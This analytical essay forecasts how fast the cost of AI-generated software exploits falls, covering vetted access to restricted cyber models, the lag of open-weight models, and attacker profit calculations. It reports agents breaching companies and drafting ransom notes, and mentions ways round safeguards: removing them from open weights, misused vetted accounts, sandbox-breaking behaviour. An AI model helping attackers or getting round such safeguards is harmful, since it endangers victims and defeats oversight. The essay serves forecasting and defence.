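There is a 10% chance that the task's cost falls to $5 within about 1.7 years and a 90% chance that it falls that far within 7. For a $500 task measured in May 2026, the 80% range therefore runs from early 2028 to the spring of 2033. Even if we knew the starting cost exactly, the range would still be 1.8 to 6.6 years, so almost all of its width comes from uncertainty about how fast the cost falls.

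These probabilities are only as reliable as the judgement that the rate has an 80% chance of lying between 2 and 13. They also assume that the errors are independent, which isn't quite right. If a task looks expensive because models have only just learned to do it, its cost will probably fall quickly at first, which narrows the range somewhat. The calculation also leaves a slightly over 1% chance that the price never falls, which seems reasonable given that computing could become scarce over the period.

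### When no amount of money buys success

All of these calculations start from the price of a success, so they don't apply to a task that a model cannot do at any price.

This seems to have been the situation for the eight publicly available models in Lee and Brumley's main tests. None of them managed to run code of the attacker's choice on any of the 41 flaws. Claude Opus 4.7's 123 runs cost an average of $29.56 each, or about $3,600 in total, without a full success.

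Repeated failures alone don't prove that a task is impossible for a model, because the success rate may be very low. If every attempt has the same small chance of success, then after spending S in total without a success, we can be 95% confident that a success costs more than about S ÷ 3 on average. For Opus 4.7, that lower limit is about $1,200. On this evidence alone, a success might have cost $1,500, in which case the projection would apply.

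Estimating a price for a failed task and applying the curve makes sense if the agent was still making progress when its budget ran out, since a larger budget might have let it succeed. Lee and Brumley found that the public models stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left, not mostly at the 300-turn limit. Opus 4.7 made partial progress on 12 flaws but never got past V8's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain such flaws. A larger budget would probably have produced more attempts that stopped at the same barrier.

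A new model can change the cost of a task at once. Mythos Preview exploited one V8 flaw in all three runs, at a median cost of $43. Testing only the public models in the standard setup would have given no price for that exploit, and no trend in token prices would have predicted $43.

Changing the scaffold can have the same effect. GPT-5.5 failed to exploit that same flaw to run its own code in the standard tests, but succeeded once when it used Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. That run cost $17.80, less than the figure for Mythos Preview, but the cost per success was about $53 if the other two runs failed and cost as much. A finding that no budget is enough for a task therefore applies only to the models and scaffolds tested.

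There was a similar jump in other tests when Mythos Preview appeared. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when they repeated the experiment. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws in several kinds of software. With two hours per task and some defences switched off, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 tasks using the intended flaw, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 157.

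Both of those reports come from Anthropic, but Epoch AI's independent analysis, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, also concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws. It adds that the difference was easy to miss on older benchmarks, where GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored near the maximum.

The Firefox result falls between the two situations. Opus 4.6 could do the task, so a price existed, but two successes are too few to estimate it well. The true average number of successes could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 7, which makes the cost per success uncertain by a factor of about 30. At the middle rate of decline, prices take more than two years to fall by that factor. When the estimate is this uncertain, the starting cost matters as much as the rate, and a forecaster would do better to run more attempts before making a projection.

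For a task that no model can do yet, the waiting time has two parts:

**T = W + ln(C₁ ÷ C*) ÷ ln(d)**

W is the time until some model first succeeds, and C₁ is the cost per success at that point. Neither can be estimated from price trends, but AISI's estimates of how fast the length of feasible cyber tasks doubles give a rough value for W. A task four times as long as the longest one that models can do reliably would take two doublings to reach, which is about 9 months at AISI's faster estimate and 16 months at its slower one.

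Suppose also that the first success costs $700, and that the price falls 13-fold in the first year and 5-fold a year after that. The task would then reach $5 about 2.5 years after the first success, or 3.3 to 3.8 years from now. This total is much less reliable than the projection for the $500 task, because W is based on the assumption that a task's difficulty depends only on its length. That assumption can fail. On the V8 flaws, the public models didn't get past the sandbox even though they had turns left.

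The cost may also fall much faster than 13-fold a year at first if the success rate jumps from one model to the next, as may have happened with Xint's browser flaw. Cheng and colleagues expected in May 2026 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. If so, several sellers could then compete to offer a capability that only one model had before.

### Testing the method on a 2024 study

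Applying the projection to an older study shows whether it would have been right. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 publicly known flaws, mostly in web software. Given each one's published description, the agent exploited 87% of the flaws within five attempts, and 40% of all attempts succeeded. The other nine models tested never succeeded.

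An average run used 347,000 input tokens and 1,700 output tokens. At GPT-4's prices of $10 and $30 per million tokens, that cost $3.52 per run, or $8.80 per successful exploit. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost $25 for the same work. They expected GPT-4 to get cheaper because GPT-3.5's price had fallen by more than two-thirds in a year.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on the same 15 flaws. A repeat today would be hard to interpret because newer models may have seen the flaws and their exploits in training, whereas 11 of the 15 were too recent to be in GPT-4's training data.

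By September 2026, OpenAI's Luna line cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. If a Luna agent used as many tokens as GPT-4 did, a run would cost about 3.6 cents. An exploit would then cost about 9 cents at the same 40% success rate, or about 4 cents at an 80% success rate.

| Forecast from $8.80 in April 2024 | Cost per exploit in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slow rate (2) | $1.65 |
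| 3-fold a year, as for GPT-3.5 | $0.62 |
| Middle rate (5) | $0.18 |
| Fast rate (13) | $0.02 |
| **Same runs at Luna's prices** | **$0.04 to $0.09** |

The cost fell from $8.80 to between 4 and 9 cents in just under two and a half years. That is a 7- to 9-fold fall per year, which is between the middle and fast rates. A projection based on GPT-3.5's threefold fall per year would have given a cost at least seven times too high.

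This check is weaker than rerunning the test, because it assumes Luna can exploit these flaws at least as often as GPT-4. That seems likely, given how well an earlier Luna model did in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues. Luna reasons at length, so it might write much more than GPT-4 did, but even ten times as much output would add less than a cent to the cost of a run. Longer attempts with more input would raise the cost more.

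The same study contains a task that cost hundreds of dollars in 2024. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 had to find each flaw before exploiting it, and it succeeded on only one of the 15 flaws, with five attempts at each. The agent took about as many actions as it did with the descriptions, so each run probably cost about the same. If only one of the 75 runs succeeded, the cost per success was about $260.

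A year and a half later, that cost would have been about $93 at the slow rate, $24 at the middle rate and $6 at the fast rate. In tests by Wiz Research and Irregular in the second half of 2025, agents also had to find web flaws for themselves, and each success cost under $10. Those flaws may have been easier, and a hidden flag told the agents when they had succeeded, so the two costs aren't directly comparable. Still, the result fits the fast rate better than the slow one. It also fits the idea that costs drop steeply just after a model first manages a task, since a model that succeeds once in 75 attempts can barely do the task.

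### Why published costs have risen

Published costs per exploit have risen despite falling inference prices because researchers have moved to harder tasks. An exploit cost $8.80 in the 2024 study and about $700, roughly 80 times as much, in the tests of Mythos Preview two years later. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 exploited flaws in software such as small web applications, while Mythos Preview had to defeat the defences of a browser that billions of people use. Lee and Brumley note that Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of the V8 flaws in their set.

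Researchers keep choosing harder tasks because a test that the best models nearly always pass can no longer show which model is better. They gain little by running it again, so published results for a task usually stop just as it becomes cheap.

Success rates fell sharply on harder tests, which raised the cost per success. In *CVE-Bench* (2025), which covers serious flaws in web applications, agents exploited at most 25% of the flaws when given a description and 13% without one. In *ReproBench* (2026), the agent gets only a flaw's identification number and must plan and carry out the whole reproduction itself. Each part of the work is worth up to 20 points, and on two of the parts GPT-5.5 came close to full marks in only one case out of 30.

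Some costs have stayed at a few dollars while the tasks became harder. *FORGE* (2026) reports that CVE-GENIE reproduced 51% of 841 known flaws at $2.77 each, which would be about $5.40 per success if the $2.77 covers failures too. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested agents on Linux kernel flaws at an average of $4.00 to $4.70 per case, including failures. Lee and Brumley report that agents in that study crashed the kernel with 56% of the flaws, which suggests roughly $7 to $8 per crash. A crash is only a step toward an exploit, but reproducing a kernel flaw in early 2026 cost about as much as exploiting a known web flaw with GPT-4 did in 2024.

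## Whose price matters when the strongest models are restricted?

The $500 starting cost for a V8 exploit comes from tests of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to vetted organisations. Someone outside that group couldn't have bought the exploit at any price, because none of the public models in the same tests produced one. A list price applies to attackers only if they can buy the capability, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made their strongest cyber capabilities unavailable to most people.

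### What outsiders could buy by December 2026

Both companies train their models to refuse certain cyber requests, and they also run classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and block some of them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of vetted access. Daybreak Blue removes the screening for approved defenders, but the model still refuses some requests. Daybreak Red provides models trained for exploit development and security testing.

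OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the same model under Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Approved users must verify their identity, accept monitoring and sign legal statements about how they will use the model.

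A model refuses particular kinds of request rather than failing at random, so most of these tasks have no price on the public version. Treating 1.5% as a success rate and multiplying the cost per success by 67 would therefore be a mistake.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The public version reviews code and writes patches but won't write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra came from Daybreak Blue access, so they overstate what an ordinary customer could buy.

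After the November releases, list prices became a worse guide to what outsiders could buy. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports OpenAI's own test on recently disclosed flaws in V8 and Chrome. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5%, although Sol's tokens cost a quarter as much. On list prices alone, this suggests a steep fall in the cost of a browser exploit, but OpenAI also tightened the default restrictions on both models so much that it considers them less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for vulnerability research, went first to select Daybreak Red customers.

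Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Fable 5.2, the public version, blocks exploit generation and penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The older Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version, through a verification programme that has had three levels of access since October, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted American public-sector teams could also use Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud.

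For vetted customers, who may include some attackers, the closed model's price is the right one to project. The Indian Express article *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. Everyone else has to wait for a model without such restrictions.

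### How far open-weight models lag

Attackers can get a restricted capability at the latest when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. After that, as AISI explains, the developer can't monitor how people use their copies or take them back, and users can remove the safeguards. Attackers may get the capability sooner, for example through a closed model with weaker restrictions or a misused vetted account, but those routes have no public price.

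Some open-weight developers also worry about cyber misuse. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That delay barely changes a projection that covers several years.

For AI in general, open models lagged the best closed models by about four months in the first part of 2026. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found an average gap of eight points. Epoch AI had reported a lag of three months in October 2025.

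Four months may be too short an estimate of the lag. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after the closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap almost entirely, so this pair alone can't establish the lag. OpenAI's own models took over eight months to gain a similar eight points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

AISI's July 2026 study, which also supplied the cost comparisons, directly measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On these, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one that was five months older. On the network range, GLM-5.2's lag was almost seven months. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

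AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models in its 4-to-7-month result, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But only eight of the 70 tasks were at the expert level, and the closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that those two models made in April 2026.

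The first test of that came on 23 July, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. They switched off the safeguards on the American models they compared it with. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

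| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network range: average steps completed, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network range: full completions in 10 attempts | not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| V8 flaws on which the model ran code of its choice, out of 41 | not reported | 0 | 20 on average |

The lag depends heavily on the task. Kimi K3 completed the network range in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. But Kimi K3 couldn't fully exploit any of the V8 flaws, although Mythos Preview had done so in the spring. The lag on V8 exploits was therefore already more than three months. The assessment was preliminary, and the single completion of the range could easily be luck.

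Later evidence suggests that open-weight models lag closed ones by longer in cyber than they do in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index in October, matched the scores of closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. A study of task lengths had put the older GLM-5 behind by 5.7 months, according to a summary by the newsletter writer Jack Clark on 4o4-ai. Six months is a sensible central estimate for a cyber projection, but open-weight models could take longer to manage a task that first became possible with Mythos Preview.

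### Adding the lag to the price

The basic projection starts from a closed model's cost, C₀, on the date of the test. An unrestricted projection starts later, from what the task costs on the first open-weight model that can do it. If that happens L years after the test and the first open-weight cost is C₁, the time until the task reaches a target cost C* is

**T = L + ln(C₁ ÷ C*) ÷ ln(d)**

where d is the annual decline factor. Compared with projecting the closed model's cost at the same rate, the date moves by

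**L + ln(C₁ ÷ C₀) ÷ ln(d)**

The second term is negative if the open-weight model starts out cheaper, so it can cancel the lag. In AISI's comparisons, the open-weight model started at between 2% and 54% of the closed model's cost.

Those comparisons don't include the cost of failed attempts, which may make each success more expensive when an open-weight model can barely do a task. Suppose a Kimi K3 attempt at the range costs $46, the same as a GLM-5.2 attempt. At one completion in ten attempts, each completion would cost $460, about a third of the roughly $1,400 for the first version of Mythos Preview. But if the true success rate were 1%, each completion would cost $4,600, making Kimi K3 the more expensive model.

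Browser exploits allow another rough comparison. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on the attempts that produced Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits, or $2,000 per exploit, in a test environment with some of the browser's defences removed. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, working from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The tasks differ, so the two figures can't be used to calculate how fast the price fell, but the GLM-5.3 result shows that an open-weight model could write browser exploits by the autumn.

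The $500 V8 task serves as an example. Mythos Preview could do it in April 2026, and the $500 figure is from May. If an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview seven months after April, at the long end of the recent cyber estimates, the unrestricted curve starts in November 2026. That is half a year after the May figure, so L is half a year. The table shows when the task would reach $5 from three possible starting costs: $200 (40% of the closed model's cost, as in AISI's GLM-5.2 comparison), $500 (the same cost), and $1,000 (double the cost, as in Epoch AI's Firefox test).

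| Starting point | Slow rate (2) | Middle rate (5) | Fast rate (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, $500 in May 2026 | January 2033 | March 2029 | March 2028 |
| Open-weight model, $200 in November 2026 | March 2032 | March 2029 | April 2028 |
| Open-weight model, $500 in November 2026 | July 2033 | September 2029 | September 2028 |
| Open-weight model, $1,000 in November 2026 | July 2034 | March 2030 | December 2028 |

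At the middle rate, the closed model's cost would fall to about $224 by November. An open-weight model that starts at $200 is already slightly below that, so the restrictions don't delay the date when the cost reaches $5. If it starts at $1,000, that date comes a year later, with half the delay due to the lag and half to the higher starting cost.

Restrictions therefore delay some attackers more than others. Someone willing to pay $500 for one exploit could have bought it in the spring if Mythos Preview had been on open sale, but because it was restricted, they have to wait until at least November. Someone who needs the cost to fall to $5 has to wait until about 2029 either way, and the restrictions may not lengthen that wait.

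If the open-weight model arrives five months later than assumed, at the same cost, every date in its rows will also be five months later. That delay is still small compared with the uncertainty about the rate.

The closed model's row is also partly hypothetical, because the price declines used for the middle and fast rates came partly from open-weight models undercutting closed ones. Until an open-weight model can do the task, a restricted model may face little competition, and its price could fall more slowly than these rates suggest. As soon as an open-weight model succeeds, a forecaster should replace the assumed starting cost with a measured one.

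### Renting a model or running it at home

Anyone can rent an open-weight model from a hosting company and pay by the token. That requires almost no money up front, but the host can still monitor its customers and close their accounts. Someone who runs the model on their own machines avoids that control and pays for hardware and electricity instead:

**cost per million tokens = (hourly depreciation + hourly electricity) ÷ millions of tokens processed per hour**

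The hardware can be expensive because the whole model has to fit in memory. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 320 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of a top gaming graphics card, and it needs more memory for the text it is processing.

An invented but plausible example shows when owning a server is cheaper. Suppose the server costs $200,000, lasts four years, uses 8 kilowatts, and processes 20 million tokens an hour, including text the model rereads. Depreciation is $5.71 an hour, and electricity at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour is $0.96. If the server is always busy, a 100-million-token attempt costs about $33, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 at its developer's advertised price. If it is busy only a tenth of the time, the attempt costs about $290. Owning is cheaper only if the server is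 busy more than about 70% of the time.

At V4-Pro's advertised price, the same number of tokens costs $1.19. The electricity alone would cost $4.80 on this server, so owning it would never be cheaper than paying the advertised price. A host can serve many customers at once and keep its machines busy, which most attackers can't do.

The hosted price is therefore usually the better starting point for a projection. Running a model privately matters mainly because no company can end the access, and a well-funded group may pay more for that. The minimum outlay for a private setup keeps out attackers with little money, but perhaps not for long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that holds for cyber tasks, the outlay would drop from hundreds of thousands of dollars to a few thousand. The wait may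 be longer for multi-step attacks, because small models are unreliable on long tasks.

### Do the restrictions buy useful time?

The case for restrictions is that defenders can use the strongest models first. AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Some of the organisations in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk. If developers repair a flaw before an open-weight model can find it, attackers can't use that model to find it later, however cheap the model becomes.

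Restrictions might also lengthen the lag. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models on hard exploits. If open-weight developers train their models partly on the outputs of closed ones, they can't easily copy skills the closed models refuse to display.

The case against is that a few months may not be long enough. The blogger jyn argued in September that the vetted programmes were running out of time because cheap models capable of dangerous hacking were already available to anyone. In jyn's view, AI can find and fix flaws quickly, but getting the fixes onto people's machines is hard. Epoch AI's Firefox test supports that concern, since GLM-5.3 turned the published fixes into exploits before users had received them, which limits the benefit of finding more flaws.

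Restricting the strongest models also hinders defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that its November restrictions limit some legitimate vulnerability research, and organisations that don't qualify for vetted access have to defend themselves with weaker tools.

On present evidence, the restrictions probably delay expensive, targeted attacks by about half a year and cheap mass attacks by less. How much that delay helps depends mainly on how quickly defenders install fixes. The count of 129,000 flaws doesn't measure this, and Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed. The most informative figure would be the share of serious flaws for which most users had installed the fix before an open-weight model could find them. A high share would support the restrictions, because it would mean they had done more than postpone the problem.

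If restrictions slow open-weight developers down, the lag should grow for restricted cyber skills relative to skills that closed models offer freely. The published figures are ambiguous. The cyber lag of 6 to 7 months is longer than the general lag of 4 months, which is consistent with restrictions working. But AISI measured an even longer cyber lag in 2025, before the vetted programmes for Mythos and Astra existed. The tests also used different tasks and models. Measuring the effect of restrictions would require running the same cyber and general tests on every major release.

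Records of real attacks would also help, if investigators could tell which models the attackers used. A sharp rise in one kind of attack soon after the release of the first open-weight model capable of it would suggest that restrictions had been holding attackers back. If such attacks were already common before the release, attackers must have had another way to carry them out.

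## At what price does an attack become worth running at scale?

The $5 target cost used in most of the projections so far is arbitrary. Whether an attack is cheap depends on how much the attacker gains from it. A $500 browser exploit is cheap for someone who can use it to steal $50,000, but someone who can steal only $50 with it would lose money.

### The break-even condition

Cormac Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, applies a simple rule to criminals who attack for profit: their average gain must exceed their cost. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, averages the gain over all attempts, including failures. He also counts every cost, including the cost of finding victims and of turning access into cash. If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, and a success is worth V, the attack pays when

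**p × V > C**

If an attempt succeeds with probability p and a success is worth V, the break-even cost is p × V, the most an attacker can spend per attempt without losing money on average. An attempt that costs C is therefore profitable on average when V > C ÷ p, meaning a success is worth more than the cost per success.

Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time and each attempt costs $300. The cost per success is $6,000, so the attacker needs targets worth more than that. If the cost of an attempt falls fivefold a year, it will be $60 after one year and $12 after two. The break-even target value will fall to $1,200 after one year and $240 after two.

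How many more targets a fall in cost brings into range depends on how value is spread among them. If the number of targets worth more than a given amount is inversely proportional to that amount, a tenfold fall in cost brings ten times as many into range, though each new target is worth less than those already in range.

The rule matters less to a government that wants secrets or a vandal who wants attention, because neither has to make the money back.

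### How attackers choose targets

Most people with weak passwords and out-of-date software never suffer serious harm. An earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, explains this by distinguishing two kinds of attack. Sending a spam email costs about the same however many people receive it, while an email based on research into its recipient takes effort for every target. A few targets hold most of the value, so attackers who have to spend effort on each target ignore nearly everyone else.

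The cost of using an AI agent still doubles when the number of targets doubles, but an agent can make the effort spent on each target much cheaper. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing bank passwords from the names of people's dogs. This would open an occasional account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the names are worth. If each name takes $2 of a person's time, a million cost $2 million. If an agent could find each one for 2 cents, a million would cost $20,000, and the attack would be profitable if it opened more than 20 accounts worth $1,000 each.

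Attackers also have to guess which targets will pay, and wrong guesses cost money. In one of Herley's examples, one target in 10,000 is profitable, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker must find a visible feature 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest, which is very hard. For comparison, by Herley's figures, a mammogram flags women who have cancer only about 14.5 times as often as women who don't.

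An attacker can tolerate more wrong guesses when each attack is cheaper. If the cost falls tenfold, the attacker needs only one success in 200, and can select targets by a feature that is 50 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. After a 35-fold fall, which takes about 2.2 years at the middle rate, a test that identifies profitable targets as well as a mammogram identifies cancer is enough. After a 500-fold fall, which takes 3.9 years, the attacker can attack everyone without choosing. These points would probably come sooner, because a lower cost also makes more targets profitable.

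### A scan that barely paid

The scan of 2,849 smart contracts is a rare case where researchers measured both the cost and the revenue in the rule. GPT-5 found two vulnerable contracts at a cost of $1,738 each, and Xiao and colleagues report that the exploits would have earned an average of $1,847 each, a profit of $109 per contract. The scan would have broken even at about $1.30 per run, just over 6% above its actual cost.

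The table shows the effect of a tenfold fall in the price of inference, with everything else unchanged.

| | October 2025 | After a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per run | $1.22 | $0.12 |
| Cost of the whole scan | $3,476 | $348 |
| Cost per vulnerable contract | $1,738 | $174 |
| Revenue per exploit | $1,847 | $1,847 |
| **Net profit per exploit** | **$109** | **$1,673** |

When the cost falls tenfold, the profit rises 15-fold because it started so close to zero. At the middle rate, the cost would fall that far in about 17 months, by March 2027.

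With only two successes, the $109 profit could easily have been a loss. The 95% confidence interval for the average cost per vulnerable contract runs from about $480 to $14,000. If costs fell tenfold, the range would be $48 to $1,400, which is entirely below the average revenue. It is unclear whether the original scan would have been profitable in the long run, but the cheaper one probably would be if revenue held up.

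A lower price could also make it worth scanning contracts that the researchers left out. They started with 9.4 million contracts, and their last filter removed about 20,650 that had less than $1,000 of liquidity, meaning money available for trading. If these have flaws at the same rate as the contracts that were scanned, each flaw would cost $1,738 to find at the original price, more than such a contract is likely to yield. At a tenth of the price, each flaw would cost $174 to find, and many of these contracts could be worth scanning.

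Repeating the scan would earn much less than the table might suggest, because the money in a flawed contract can be taken only once. An independent rescuer recovered the money at risk in one of the two contracts and returned it to its owners. In the other, a real attacker used the flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it. The 2,849 contracts had accumulated over six months, so a year of new contracts would contain about four such flaws, worth roughly $7,400 in total. To earn more, an attacker would have to search other kinds of contract, use a better model, or find a contract that holds a lot of money. Xiao and colleagues found that revenue depended mainly on how much money a contract held and hardly at all on its code's complexity.

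### Why stolen cryptocurrency is a special case

Smart contracts remove most of the difficulties that Herley describes. Their code and balances are public, so an attacker can see what a target is worth before spending anything on it. The attacker can test an exploit in a simulation and learn exactly how much it would earn. The exploit then moves the money without the victim having to agree to anything.

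Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so thieves who break into bank accounts recruit "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that banks can't reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does.

Access to an ordinary computer is worth even less. According to figures Herley cites, criminals paid about $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. Using an agent to break into home computers for $5 each would lose money at those prices, but $5 would be a tiny expense for an attacker who could extort $10,000 from a company.

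### Costs that remain when inference is nearly free

The $109 profit counts only the model's fees. A real attacker would also pay for servers and accounts, check the results, avoid detection, supervise the agent and collect the money. Let I be the inference cost per success today and F all the other costs per success. If inference gets cheaper by a factor of d each year and the other costs stay the same, the total cost after t years is

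**C(t) = I ÷ d^t + F**

Suppose a success costs $300 in inference and $100 in everything else.

| Years from now | Slow rate (2) | Middle rate (5) | Fast rate (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| 1 | $250 | $160 | $123 |
| 2 | $175 | $112 | $102 |
| 3 | $138 | $102 | $100 |
| 5 | $109 | $100 | $100 |

As inference gets cheaper, the total approaches the $100 of other costs, so it can never fall more than fourfold. After two years at the middle rate, the total is $112, but a projection that left out the other costs would give $12.

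Inference is therefore trivially cheap when making it cheaper would hardly change which targets are worth attacking. A reasonable cutoff is a tenth of the attack's other costs. If those costs are $100, the cutoff is $10, and the $500 browser exploit would reach it around October 2028 at the middle rate. If an attack needs $5,000 of human work to collect a ransom, $500 of inference is already trivially cheap. For a fully automated theft with other costs of $1, inference would have to fall to 10 cents, which would take over five years.

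The other costs per success also depend on the scale of the attack. A $2,000 setup cost adds $20 to the cost of each success if there are 100 successes, but only $2 if there are 1,000. A lower inference price can therefore reduce F indirectly by making larger campaigns affordable.

### Which of the other costs is AI reducing?

The clearest evidence is about human labour. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against roughly 30 organisations. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reports Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work human hackers normally do, with people stepping in a few times per attempt. If people still do a tenth of the work, labour costs can fall at most tenfold.

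Other cases show smaller savings. Russian-speaking hackers used the AI agent in Cursor, a programming tool, in attacks on seven companies. A researcher quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* estimated that it made them 30% to 50% faster, which would cut the time per attack by a quarter to a third. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacker whose DeepSeek agent found targets and started attacks on its own, but the confirmed damage came from exploits the hacker carried out by hand.

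By October 2026, at least one attacker could breach websites at scale with very little work. Reuters' *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* describes a hacker who gave AI agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions and had them attack more than 1,200 websites. The agents broke into over 100, using about $5,000 worth of tokens, or about $4 per site attempted and $50 per success. The $50 is a researcher's estimate rather than a confirmed bill, as TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes. The agents ran on Cairn, a free open-source platform, so the hacker didn't have to write a scaffold.

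AI also helps attackers collect money. An extortionist who targeted at least 17 organisations had Claude analyse stolen financial records to decide how much to demand and write the ransom notes, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025). But the victim still has to pay. Reuters journalist Raphael Satter found that the hackers in the Cursor case had listed one victim, a Louisiana title insurance company, on their leak site. Such a listing usually means the hackers tried and failed to get a ransom.

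There is less evidence that AI is making results cheaper to check. Claude sometimes invented passwords during the 2025 campaign, and an attacker who can't tell real passwords from false ones has to test them all.

Avoiding detection may even have become harder for careless users of AI. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) reports that the DeepSeek agent scanned over 460 targets and breached at least three organisations before it accidentally exposed its own working files, which revealed the operation. A researcher discovered the $50 break-ins because the hacker had left Cairn open to the internet. These cases can't show how often AI agents expose attackers, because careful attackers are less likely to appear in such reports.

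These cases give no evidence that AI makes servers cheaper or money mules easier to recruit, so a cautious projection should let the cost of labour fall but hold the costs of servers and mules fixed.

### What defenders get from the same price falls

Defenders also benefit from falling prices, because they use the same models. In the break-even rule, p drops to zero on every system that has installed the fix for a flaw.

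Kassianik and colleagues compared attack and defence by testing agents on a defensive task as well as on their capture-the-flag challenges. In the defensive task, agents searched a fictional company's logs to answer 31 questions about two past attacks and earned points for each correct answer.

Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the defence points at $2.98 per 1,000 points, or about 31 cents per attempt at a question, compared with 81 cents per attempt at an attack challenge. These figures don't show that defence is cheaper, because the tasks differ and points can't be converted into attack challenges solved.

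It is more useful to look at what extra spending achieved. Kassianik and colleagues calculated what each agent would have scored if every attempt had stopped at $0.80, and compared this with its score on the full budget.

| Agent | Gain on attack tasks, percentage points | Gain on defence tasks, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |

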